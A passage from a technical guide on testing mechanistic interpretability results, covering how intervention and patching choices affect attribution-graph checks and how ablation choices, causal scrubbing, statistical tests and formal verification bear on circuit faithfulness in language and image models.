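Iterative patching lets the change spread within the range. After changing the feature, one recomputes the transcoder features that read from the affected layers, decodes them, and repeats this up to the end of the range, then puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model. This includes knock-on effects that constrained patching suppresses, but within the range the transcoder computes them instead of the original model, and its errors can build up with each round of encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues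 uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained and direct-effects patching, so a paper that used the library should name the mode.

No single intervention layer captures a feature's entire effect. Suppose a feature reads from layer 1 and the intervention layer is 5. The patch changes features at layer 3, but their effects on MLPs 4 and 5 are lost because the outputs of those MLPs are fixed. With an earlier intervention layer, the patch leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers.

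The best intervention layer also depends on where the next step in the path is. In the acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, the "Analytics" features mostly affect the answer through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features at layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the intervention layer moved towards the end of the model. A graph can predict how an effect varies with the intervention layer, and checking that prediction is a stricter test than a single patch.

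In their case studies, however, they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Picking the largest effect makes a graph look better than it is, especially when the effects are small. Fixing the layer in advance, or reporting results for all layers, avoids this.

### Direct edges are almost guaranteed to pass

If we suppress a feature and measure the change in another feature that it feeds directly, the test is almost certain to confirm the edge between them, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. With attention frozen, the source's decoder vector reaches the target's encoder through fixed linear steps, and the edge weight is the result of those same steps. If the intervention layer is the target's own layer, confirmation is guaranteed because no MLP in between can respond.

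In the toy network, b lowers h by 2 because h is a sum that includes b. The effect on y is more informative, since it depends on how h affects y. Likewise, if a graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a word, suppressing A automatically lowers B, so the effects on C and the word are the real test of the graph.

Some of the case studies include good tests of this kind. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for "Michael Jordan" and for "sport" feed the answer along parallel paths. Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the other group. The small effect is as important to the test as the large one, because the graph predicts little connection between the two groups.

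Another case study covers Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph shows one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway and left the approximate-size pathways mostly intact, as predicted. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should produce 92 (from 6 + 6), but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which pathway would change, but not exactly how.

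### Strong steering and the size of effects

These interventions are often much stronger than ablation. Ameisen and colleagues usually multiplied activations by −1, which changes them twice as much as setting them to 0 would. In the acronym prompt, multiplying the "say _A" group by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, and they had to use a factor of −5 to see a clear effect. One reason was that this group contained only one feature, while "say D_" contained six.

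Hanna and colleagues tested an attribution graph from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4, raised the "California" features to ten times their value, and patched layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the features to have an effect. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. But multiplying the Texas features by −4 changes them five times as much as ablating them would, so the result is a weak test of whether the edge weights are the right size.

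Ratios can exaggerate weak effects. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested interventions on rhyme planning in open models. With the protocol fixed, the best ratio of the target word's probability with the intervention to its probability without it varied by more than six orders of magnitude, and the ordering depended on the transcoder rather than the model. In one case the probability rose 33,860-fold but only to 0.009, and in another it rose 157-fold but only to 0.0000045. The paper recommends reporting the absolute probability, the baseline and a measure of behaviour. Its results also suggest that an intervention may fail because the transcoder is weak, even if the hypothesis behind it is right.

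### Does influence predict the effects of ablation?

Case studies test only a few chosen paths. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts. They measured how much each ablation changed the model's output distribution and compared this with three predictors. A feature's influence on the output (the strength of all its paths to the logits) predicted the effect best, followed by its direct edge to the logits and then its activation. Indirect paths therefore add information that the direct edges lack.

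They ran a similar test between pairs of features. Each ablation used constrained patching over three layers, starting at the ablated feature's layer. They divided the change in each downstream feature's activation by its original activation, then compared the absolute value of this ratio with the influence in the graph. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72 over the 20 prompts.

This is a substantial correlation, but it has two weaknesses as evidence for the graph. The pairs include direct connections, which are nearly certain to pass when attention is frozen. And since influence has no sign, a connection that excites a feature in the graph but inhibits it in the model would also pass.

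*DifFRACT* ran a related test on FLUX.1[schnell], using the 86 target features for which it had measured conservation residuals. From each target's graph, before merging and pruning, it took the 30 features with the most influence on the others. It ablated each one at its own position by subtracting its contribution from the MLP output, then measured the change in the pre-activations of the other 29, giving 870 ordered pairs per graph. Effects only run forwards through the layers, so at most half of the pairs can show an effect. The paper discarded pairs where both the prediction and the effect were essentially zero.

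The ablations took place in the unmodified model. *DifFRACT* points out that running them in the local replacement model would be circular, because the graph comes from that model.

| Correlation of influence with ablation effect | Image targets (51) | Text targets (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, mean | 0.676 | 0.545 |
| Spearman, range | 0.346 to 0.895 | 0.323 to 0.730 |
| Pearson, mean | 0.769 | 0.744 |

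The Pearson correlations are higher because a few pairs with large effects dominate them, and the graph predicts those pairs well. Spearman's correlation gives every pair's rank the same weight. Two pairs with low or medium influence and about the same predicted effect can differ tenfold or more in their actual effect. A graph therefore identifies the strongest connections more reliably than it ranks the weaker ones. The targets came from the paper's own case studies, so they aren't a random sample of features.

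*DifFRACT* calls its image result comparable to the 0.72 for language models, but notes that the tests aren't identical. They differ in almost every design choice:

| | Ameisen and colleagues | *DifFRACT* |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Language model | Image generator |
| Transcoders | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
| Features ablated | Every feature in the graph | The 30 most influential in each graph |
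| MLP layers patched | Three | One |
| Attention | Frozen | Free to change |
| Measured effect | Relative change in activation | Absolute change in pre-activation |
| Sample | 20 prompts | 86 target features |
| Mean Spearman correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 for image, 0.55 for text |

Some of these choices should make *DifFRACT*'s test harder. Selecting only influential features narrows the range of predictions, which usually lowers a correlation. Letting attention change allows effects that the graph doesn't model. The difference between 0.72 and 0.68 therefore can't show which graphs are more accurate.

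Comparisons within *DifFRACT* are safer. The median Spearman correlation for image targets was 0.69 on FLUX.1[schnell], 0.64 on FLUX.1[dev] and 0.57 on SD3.5-medium. These medians are much closer together than the models' conservation residuals. Computing the inputs of more features helped only slightly. On 30 targets, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 backward passes increased the average correlation from 0.658 to 0.691, while the pruned graphs grew from 317 to 652 nodes.

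Testing only a graph's strong edges can't reveal connections that the graph has missed. Der and colleagues ran 36,000 interventions across 300 conversations and three types of features, all on the 40 highest-weighted edges between layers in each graph. They found that edge weights agreed substantially with measured effects, but the agreement declined as conversations grew longer.

### Comparing responses to the same perturbation

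Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change at one token position in this model and the original, then compared how activations changed at each later layer. They added a random direction to the residual stream, added a feature's encoder vector, or altered an upstream feature. They consider the last type of change the most realistic, because the model may hardly use random directions, and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder vectors.

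The error nodes make the two models agree exactly when there is no perturbation, so only their responses to a perturbation are informative. One layer after the perturbation, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because at a cosine similarity of 0.8 even the best rescaling leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared size of the response unmatched. In more detailed results for the largest transcoder, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and type of perturbation.

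Agreement between the local replacement model and the original model got worse with depth. The predicted direction of the response drifted gradually, but its predicted size could be badly wrong after several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect normalisation is the cause. If a perturbation doubles the size of the residual stream, the original model divides by a number twice as large, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old one.

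Larger cross-layer transcoders reconstructed the model's activations better but were slightly less faithful under perturbation, so a low reconstruction error can't replace this test. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarities as cross-layer ones and lower squared errors one layer after the perturbation, but errors built up slightly faster over later layers in the largest per-layer transcoders.

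These results are compatible with the successful case studies, which mostly changed groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the layer where it was strongest. A graph can pass such tests and still predict poorly how one feature affects another several layers later.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the results of replacing a single MLP, replacing all MLPs while giving each its original input, and replacing all MLPs while letting earlier errors affect later inputs. This comparison doesn't require choosing features to perturb. If the replacement copied each MLP's computation exactly, all three results would be similar. A large gap between the last two means that the replacement responds poorly to its own errors, so its response to an intervention may also be unreliable.

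### What frozen attention leaves out

Both tests by Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both the original model and the replacement. This isolates the pathways that a graph describes, but it also hides the pathways that the graph omits. Suppose a feature's only role is to make a head attend to the right word. The graph gives the feature no edge to the output, and ablating it under frozen attention has no effect, so the graph's prediction appears correct. If attention were free to change, the same ablation could eliminate the answer. In the acronym graph, "National" has very little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through attention.

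This omission can make a graph nearly useless. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph doesn't show how the model finds the earlier "Sally". In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

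Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this step. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at the position that is attending (the query) and at the position it might attend to (the key). If we write each of these as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

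Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of a query feature and a key feature, uᵢ and vⱼ are their vectors, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The sum also includes bias and error terms, which make it exact by construction. With 100 active features on each side, the sum covers 10,000 feature pairs, so in practice one lists only those with the largest terms.

How much attention a position gets depends on its score relative to the scores of other positions. If one position scores 3 and the only alternative scores 0, the first gets 95% of the attention. If the alternative also scores 3, the first gets half. Explaining why a head attended to one word may therefore require explaining why it didn't attend to another, and the method doesn't yet find these inhibitory effects automatically.

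The extended graphs also record how much each head contributes to each edge. This was impractical in the earlier graphs because an edge could pass through a different head at each layer. With ten heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, five layers allow 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by learning features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. However, attributions through MLPs are then no longer linear, and transcoder graphs rely on that linearity to add up exactly.

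For "Aunt Sally", the new method shows that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their effect on the attention scores of selected heads. The model then suggested generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". Producing this change required intervening on between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough, apparently because other heads otherwise compensate.

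For the multiple-choice question, the attention heads that carry the answer respond to "correct answer" features at option B (1945). The researchers tested this by weakening these features there and adding them to a wrong option. How the model computes them remains unclear because error nodes obscure the features' inputs from other tokens.

A third example shows why it matters which head carries an edge. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from similar features at "banana", but through different heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour matches and another when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the heads' query input changed the answer from yes to no. A graph that adds up the contributions of all heads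 would not show this distinction.

Two other approaches analyze a modified model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads use fewer connections. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then takes 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, the simpler graph describes the retrained model and may not apply to the original. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses sparse replacements for both attention layers and MLPs. Each replacement explains more than 60% of the variance in the output it imitates, but this doesn't test whether it responds to an intervention as the original layer would.

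### A procedure for testing sign, rank and size

1. Write down the predictions before intervening. Influence can't supply the sign or size of an effect, because it uses absolute values. Instead, multiply the change in the source's activation by the connection strengths along each path, and add up the paths. If A has an activation of 2, its connection to B has a strength of 0.5 and B's connection to C has a strength of −3, ablating A should lower B by 1 and raise C by 3.
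2. Use targets at least two steps from the source. Report direct edges separately, as a test of the software.
3. Draw pairs from the whole range of predicted effects, including pairs with predictions near zero and features that pruning removed.
4. Fix the type of patching and the intervention layer in advance. Start with a plain ablation, and use stronger steering only as an additional test.
5. Report the share of effects with the right sign, the rank correlation and the ratio of measured to predicted size. For changes in the output, also give the absolute values before and after.
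6. Repeat the interventions with attention free to change.

The controls in step 3 can change the conclusion. Suppose a graph predicts effects of −4, −2 and +1, and the measured effects are −2, −1 and +0.5. The signs and ranks all match, and each measured effect is half the predicted size. Adding a control pair with a predicted effect of 0 and a measured effect of −1.5 lowers the rank correlation of the absolute values from 1 to 0.4, because the graph missed the second-largest measured effect.

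When a prediction fails, four values for the same intervention help locate the cause:

| Value | Likely cause of a difference from the row above |
|---|---|
| Effect predicted by adding up paths in the graph | – |
| Effect in the local replacement model, rerun with the intervention | Features switching on or off |
| Effect in the original model with attention frozen | Transcoder errors or normalisation changing |
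| Effect in the original model with attention free | Changes in attention patterns |

When b is removed from the toy network, the first value is a fall of 2 and the last two are falls of 1, so the whole discrepancy comes from the ReLU. If the last two values differ substantially in a language model, a better transcoder for the MLPs won't fix the graph, and the next step is to find out which heads changed their attention and why.

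## Checking a circuit by ablating the rest of the model

A circuit without edge weights makes no numerical predictions, but we can still measure its faithfulness by ablating the rest of the model. The resulting score depends on both the circuit and the values that replace the ablated activations.

### Three criteria from the indirect-object study

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested their circuit of 26 heads against three criteria that later work still builds on. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, and F(X) for the average metric when we ablate everything outside X. C∖K is the circuit without the components in K. The criteria are:

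- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Coverage (their "completeness"): |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is a subset K of the other components for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

The full model's average logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit keeps 87% of it, so the faithfulness gap is about 0.46.

The checks remove subsets K to account for backup components. Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme, illustrate this with a model that needs A for half of its task and either B₁ or B₂ for the other half. B₁ normally inhibits B₂, which takes over if B₁ is ablated. The circuit {A, B₁} is faithful, with a score of 1. But if we ablate B₁, the circuit's score drops to 0.5 while the full model's stays at 1, so the circuit is incomplete without B₂. After we add B₂, removing B₁ alone changes nothing,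 which makes B₁ look unnecessary. Minimality also lets us remove B₂ first, and removing B₁ then lowers the score to 0.5.

There are too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, groups of heads with the same role, and subsets found by a greedy search for the largest gap. A circuit that passes could therefore still have a bad subset that the search missed.

The formulas can also conflict with the ideas behind them. In another example by Niels and Iván, A performs the task perfectly alone. Two other components always output +1 and −1, which cancel, but the output is wrong if only one of them is present. The circuit {A, +1} therefore scores 0, and it fails the coverage test because coverage is the same as faithfulness when K is empty. Removing the +1 component leaves {A}, which passes, so an "incomplete" circuit becomes complete by losing a component.

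The same model also shows a problem with minimality. The circuit {A, +1, −1} passes the minimality check because removing any one component ruins the output, but {A} also passes and is smaller. If we treat +1 and −1 as a single component, the larger circuit is no longer minimal, even though the computation hasn't changed.

### What replaces an ablated activation

The +1 and −1 example assumes zero ablation, which sets ablated activations to zero. Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another prompt. Both would leave the constant components at +1 and −1, so {A, +1} would pass the check.

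The toy network shows how the choice of ablation changes what belongs in a circuit. Let a third component, c, supply the constant −2, and test the circuit {a, b} at x = 1, where the full model gives y = 1. Zero ablation of c gives h = 1 + 2 = 3, so y = 3 and the circuit scores 300%. Mean or resample ablation leaves c at −2, so the circuit scores 100%. The circuit therefore has to include c under zero ablation, but can leave it out under mean or resample ablation.

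| Replacement | What the circuit gets for free | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing, not even constants | Activations unlike any the model normally produces |
| Mean over general text | Whatever is typical of text in general | An average that never occurs on a real prompt |
| Mean over task prompts | Whatever the task prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next | The same |
| Activation from another task prompt | The same, with realistic variation | A push towards a particular wrong answer |
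| Activation from a matched corrupted prompt | Everything the two prompts share | Missing any mechanism whose input is the same in both |

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. A claim that a component doesn't matter usually means that it carries no information relevant to the task, and replacing its activation with its activation on another, random input tests that. Zero and mean ablation instead test whether the behaviour survives in a slightly different model. For example, suppose a component outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, and the next layer squares it. Resampling keeps the squared value at 1, but mean ablation changes it to 0.

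Researchers also have to choose between ablating nodes and ablating edges. Suppose the proposed circuit is the chain P → Q → R, but in the model R also receives P directly, with Q = P and R = P + Q. When P = 1, R = 2. No node lies outside the circuit, so node ablation changes nothing and the score is 100%. Edge ablation replaces the input from P to R with zero, which leaves R = 1 and a score of 50%. Node ablation therefore tests a larger circuit than the one proposed, because it keeps every connection between the circuit's nodes.

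### Averages and scores above 100%

Researchers often report faithfulness as a percentage of the full model's metric, and there are two ways to average it. Take three prompts with these invented logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600% |

The ratio of the averages is 9.1/10.1, or 90%, while the average of the ratios is 257%. The third prompt causes nearly all of the difference, although the circuit's error there is only 0.5, half its error on the first prompt. The 87% that Wang and colleagues report is a ratio of averages.

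A ratio of averages can hide errors that cancel. If the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 1 and 7, the ratio is 100%. The average absolute difference per prompt is 3, which shows the mismatch.

A circuit that scores 120% is as far from the model's behaviour as one that scores 80%. Scores above 100% can come from small denominators, as in the table, from zero-ablating a constant, as in the toy network, or from leaving out components that make the right answer less likely. For instance, a circuit without negative name movers such as head 10.7 may predict the right name more strongly than the full model does.

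Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, patch a circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run and average this ratio over pairs of prompts:

faithfulness = (patched metric − corrupted metric) / (clean metric − corrupted metric)

One of their circuits for Llama 3.2 3B scores 1.54, while the corresponding circuits for three other models score 1.02 or 1.03. A few pairs with small denominators could produce the 1.54, and so could missing components that oppose the answer. Distinguishing these explanations would take more than the average, but the scores of the individual pairs could be enough.

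### How much the choices matter

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested published circuits and found that their scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation. The indirect-object study had specified particular connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the average score was much higher, close to 150%. Few individual prompts scored close to 100%, and some exceeded 10,000%. Prompts with the two names in one order scored consistently higher than prompts with the other order. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations, and about four were enough to reproduce the published 87%. Miller and colleagues attribute the lower scores with few prompts to noise in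 the mean, which pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

They found similar problems with the docstring circuit, which predicts argument names in the documentation of Python functions. Its discoverers had resampled the heads outside the circuit and reported 58% accuracy, compared with 56% for the full model. The score fell sharply when the circuit was left intact only at the token positions it specifies. Switching from resampling to mean ablation greatly raised the scores of the edge-level circuit.

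Resampling reduced accuracy to zero in a third case, a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. When mean ablation destroys the relevant information, accuracy falls to chance, one in three. A resampled activation comes from a different athlete and pushes the model towards that athlete's sport. The original study used mean ablation to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the full circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

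Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task, so we can't ask for the best circuit for a set of prompts without saying how we will isolate it. The choice also affects benchmarks. One benchmark used Tracr models whose "correct" circuits came from zero ablation, while the three discovery algorithms under test used resampling, and the algorithms did fairly badly. After Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits with resampling and made all the algorithms work on edges, all three found them perfectly.

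### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can be faithful even if the researchers are wrong about what its parts do. Causal scrubbing tests those descriptions as well. The hypothesis has to state which quantity each important component represents and which components feed into it. The test then works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input.
2. For each important component, pick a random input on which the quantity it represents has the same value, and compute the component's activation from that input.
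3. For the unimportant components, use activations from a random input.
4. Repeat this for the components further upstream, then average the metric over many runs.

Suppose the hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. On the input (5, 6, 7), we may take A's activation from (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, but we may not take B's, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. The third number can be anything because neither check uses it.

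Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On a scale where the original model scores 100% and randomly shuffled labels score 0%, two partial hypotheses recovered 88% and 84% of the performance. Combining them recovered 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, each of which can lower performance. For induction heads in a two-layer model, a simple account of the mechanism recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow along additional paths raised the figure to 86%.

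A hypothesis can score highly and still be wrong. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component represents. A hypothesis that omits components working against the behaviour can also score too high, for the same reason that faithfulness can exceed 100%. One author later wrote that the method's negative results led the team to abandon interpretability work within months, and suggested that others rarely use it partly because it makes explanations look bad.

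### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the usual criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six known circuits. Two come from Tracr models. The others are the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit in a four-layer model, and an induction circuit in a two-layer model.

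The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outperforms the full model on a prompt. If they are equivalent, this should happen about half the time, and the test allows the fraction to differ from one half by up to 0.1. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's score on each prompt is still statistically related to the full model's. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the two scores should be unrelated.

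The minimality test compares each edge in the circuit with edges that are presumably unnecessary. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change in the score. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times. Removing an edge from the original circuit should have a larger effect than 90% of these random removals. The circuit fails if even one edge is significantly below that standard, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

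| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring circuit passes the minimality test in the paper's main results, but the appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing. According to the appendix, fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges are distinguishable from the random ones.

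None of the four circuits from trained models comes close to passing the equivalence test. The indirect-object circuit outperforms the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three do so on 3% to 10%. But the test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model would fail, while one that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

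The independence test has the opposite weakness, because a circuit passes if the test detects no relationship. A small sample makes a pass more likely, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the test misses a real dependence. The induction circuit's pass (p = 0.67) is therefore weaker evidence than the failures of the indirect-object and docstring circuits (p = 0.01 for both).

Comparisons with random circuits are more favourable. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits are significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two are more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. These circuits are therefore not arbitrary, though some contain many unnecessary edges. Removing about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, or a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, does not reduce faithfulness.

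Shi and colleagues also found that ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating an equally large random set of edges from outside that circuit. When the random sets came from the whole model, this was no longer true of the docstring circuit. Ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the indirect-object or Greater-Than circuit, which fits the negative cross-interaction between the indirect-object circuit and the remaining heads. This happened when activations were replaced with those from corrupted prompts but not when they were set to zero, so the amount of damage is a poor measure of a circuit's quality by itself.

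### Circuits in weight-sparse models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its mean activation over the pretraining data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

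Mean ablation was chosen partly because patching between matched prompts made good scores easier to reach but produced unsatisfying circuits. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching one into the other doesn't disturb the mechanism that copies the name, and the circuit leaves that mechanism out. Replacing activations with their mean over general text removes the name, so the circuit has to include the mechanism.

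Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. The circuits held up much worse when irrelevant nodes were replaced with arbitrary values from the pretraining data than under mean ablation, and activations that should be interchangeable were interchangeable on only some tasks. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that such activations should then usually hurt performance and make the circuit look worse. The toy network's 300% shows that this can't be relied on for every metric, though it is more plausible for a loss, which increases with errors in either direction.

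Caution is also warranted because the search targets a fixed task loss, which rewards a circuit for performing the task, not for matching the full model. The search also rescales and shifts the circuit's final logits before measuring the loss, which can compensate for something the ablation removed. Gao and colleagues say they are unsure whether this adjustment is principled.

Testing a circuit's predictions on the unpruned model gives better evidence and doesn't depend on the choice of ablation. For example, one circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

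### Guarantees for a continuous range of values

Testing a circuit with zeros, a mean or a sample of activations covers only a few of the values that the outside components could take. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the circuit to work for all of them. A circuit C is patching-robust on an input x if

‖f_C(x | outside = α) − f_M(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the outside components can produce on inputs in Z

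where f_C and f_M are the outputs of the circuit and the full model, Z is a continuous region of inputs, and δ is the tolerance. This is resample ablation judged by its worst case instead of its average.

To prove this, they join the full network to a copy of the circuit. The full network receives any input from Z and supplies the activations outside the circuit, while the circuit receives x. Software for verifying neural networks then computes a guaranteed bound on the difference in outputs. They ran the same greedy search three times on small image classifiers, removing components as long as the circuit passed a test. One run tested the circuit with the outside activations set to zero, another with them set to their means, and the third with the verifier.

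| Dataset | Robust when found with zeros | Robust when found with means | Average size (zeros / verifier) | Seconds per circuit with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 65.6 | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 17.0 | 715 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 34.3 | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 | 176 |

All the circuits found with the verifier are robust because the search rejects any that aren't. Requiring robustness hardly changes the circuits' size. The usual methods take well under a second but often return a circuit that fails somewhere in the region. Verification doesn't yet scale to large language models, so for those models it can only be approximated by testing circuits with many different resampled values.

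Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example combines six components by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components compute v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0, so the full output is x₂.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
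| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | {v₁} |

Removing components one at a time can get stuck at {v₁, v₂, v₃} because v₂ and v₃ cancel, like the +1 and −1 components, and must be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this greedy search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Combined robustness to inputs and patched values is monotonic under certain conditions, but ordinary faithfulness scores often aren't. For example, the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness rises and falls as Shi and colleagues remove edges, so a one-at-a-time search on that task may keep components that could be removed in groups.

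### Deleting the circuit and searching again

Backups are another reason to look beyond the first circuit. In the OR version of the toy network, {a} is perfectly faithful, but if we delete a and repeat the search, we find {b}.

Punzo and colleagues ran this test on circuits for animacy, the distinction between living agents and inanimate causes. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should be completed with a person, whereas "The victim was blinded by the" suggests a thing. They chose edges using gradient-based scores, and the resulting circuits were at least 85% faithful in four models. The circuit for Qwen 3 4B needed only 1.74% of the edges, and the others needed 7% to 13%. Random circuits of the same size had almost no faithfulness, scoring 86 to 94 percentage points lower.

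Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while ablating other sets of 20 edges caused no comparable drop. Punzo and colleagues then removed either these 20 edges or the whole circuit and ran the discovery method again on what was left. Neither search found a strong replacement, which they take as further evidence that the edges are necessary.

The result is good evidence against an independent second circuit that the same method could find, but weaker evidence against backups for individual parts. The connection from the input to the first MLP is among the highest-scoring edges, and it seems to carry information about the verb to everything downstream. Deleting it could remove information that a backup needs. Deleting only the later edges would be a better test for backups in later layers. A second discovery method that doesn't rely on gradients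 would also help.

### Choosing and reporting an ablation

1. Match the ablation to the claim. If the circuit lists edges, ablate edges, and if it specifies token positions, ablate at those positions. Then decide what the circuit should have to compute. To include the mechanism that recognises that a name comes next, use zeros or a mean over general text. To take that as given, use a mean over task prompts.
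2. Use the same ablation for discovery and for the main test, then repeat the test with at least one other type. A mean over general text and resampling from task prompts make a useful pair because they give the circuit different information for free. If the scores differ, check which component normally supplies that information.
3. Use prompts that played no part in discovery. Report the metric for the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model, and say how the percentage was averaged. Add the median and spread over prompts.
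4. Compare the circuit with random circuits of equal size under each ablation. To show that it beats at least 90% of random circuits, at the usual 5% significance level, it has to beat 96 out of a sample of 100. Since most small random circuits can't perform the task at all, try larger ones too.
5. Ablate the circuit and leave the rest intact, again with random sets of equal size for comparison. Then remove groups of edges from the circuit to look for unnecessary parts, and repeat the search without the circuit to look for backups.

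With invented numbers, a usable report might read: "The circuit keeps 82% of the average logit difference on 1,000 new prompts (median per prompt 79%) when we replace all other edges with their means over task prompts. It keeps 61% when we resample them. The best of 100 random circuits with the same number of edges keeps 9% with mean replacement and 6% with resampling."

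## Checking that results survive an equivalent rewriting of the model

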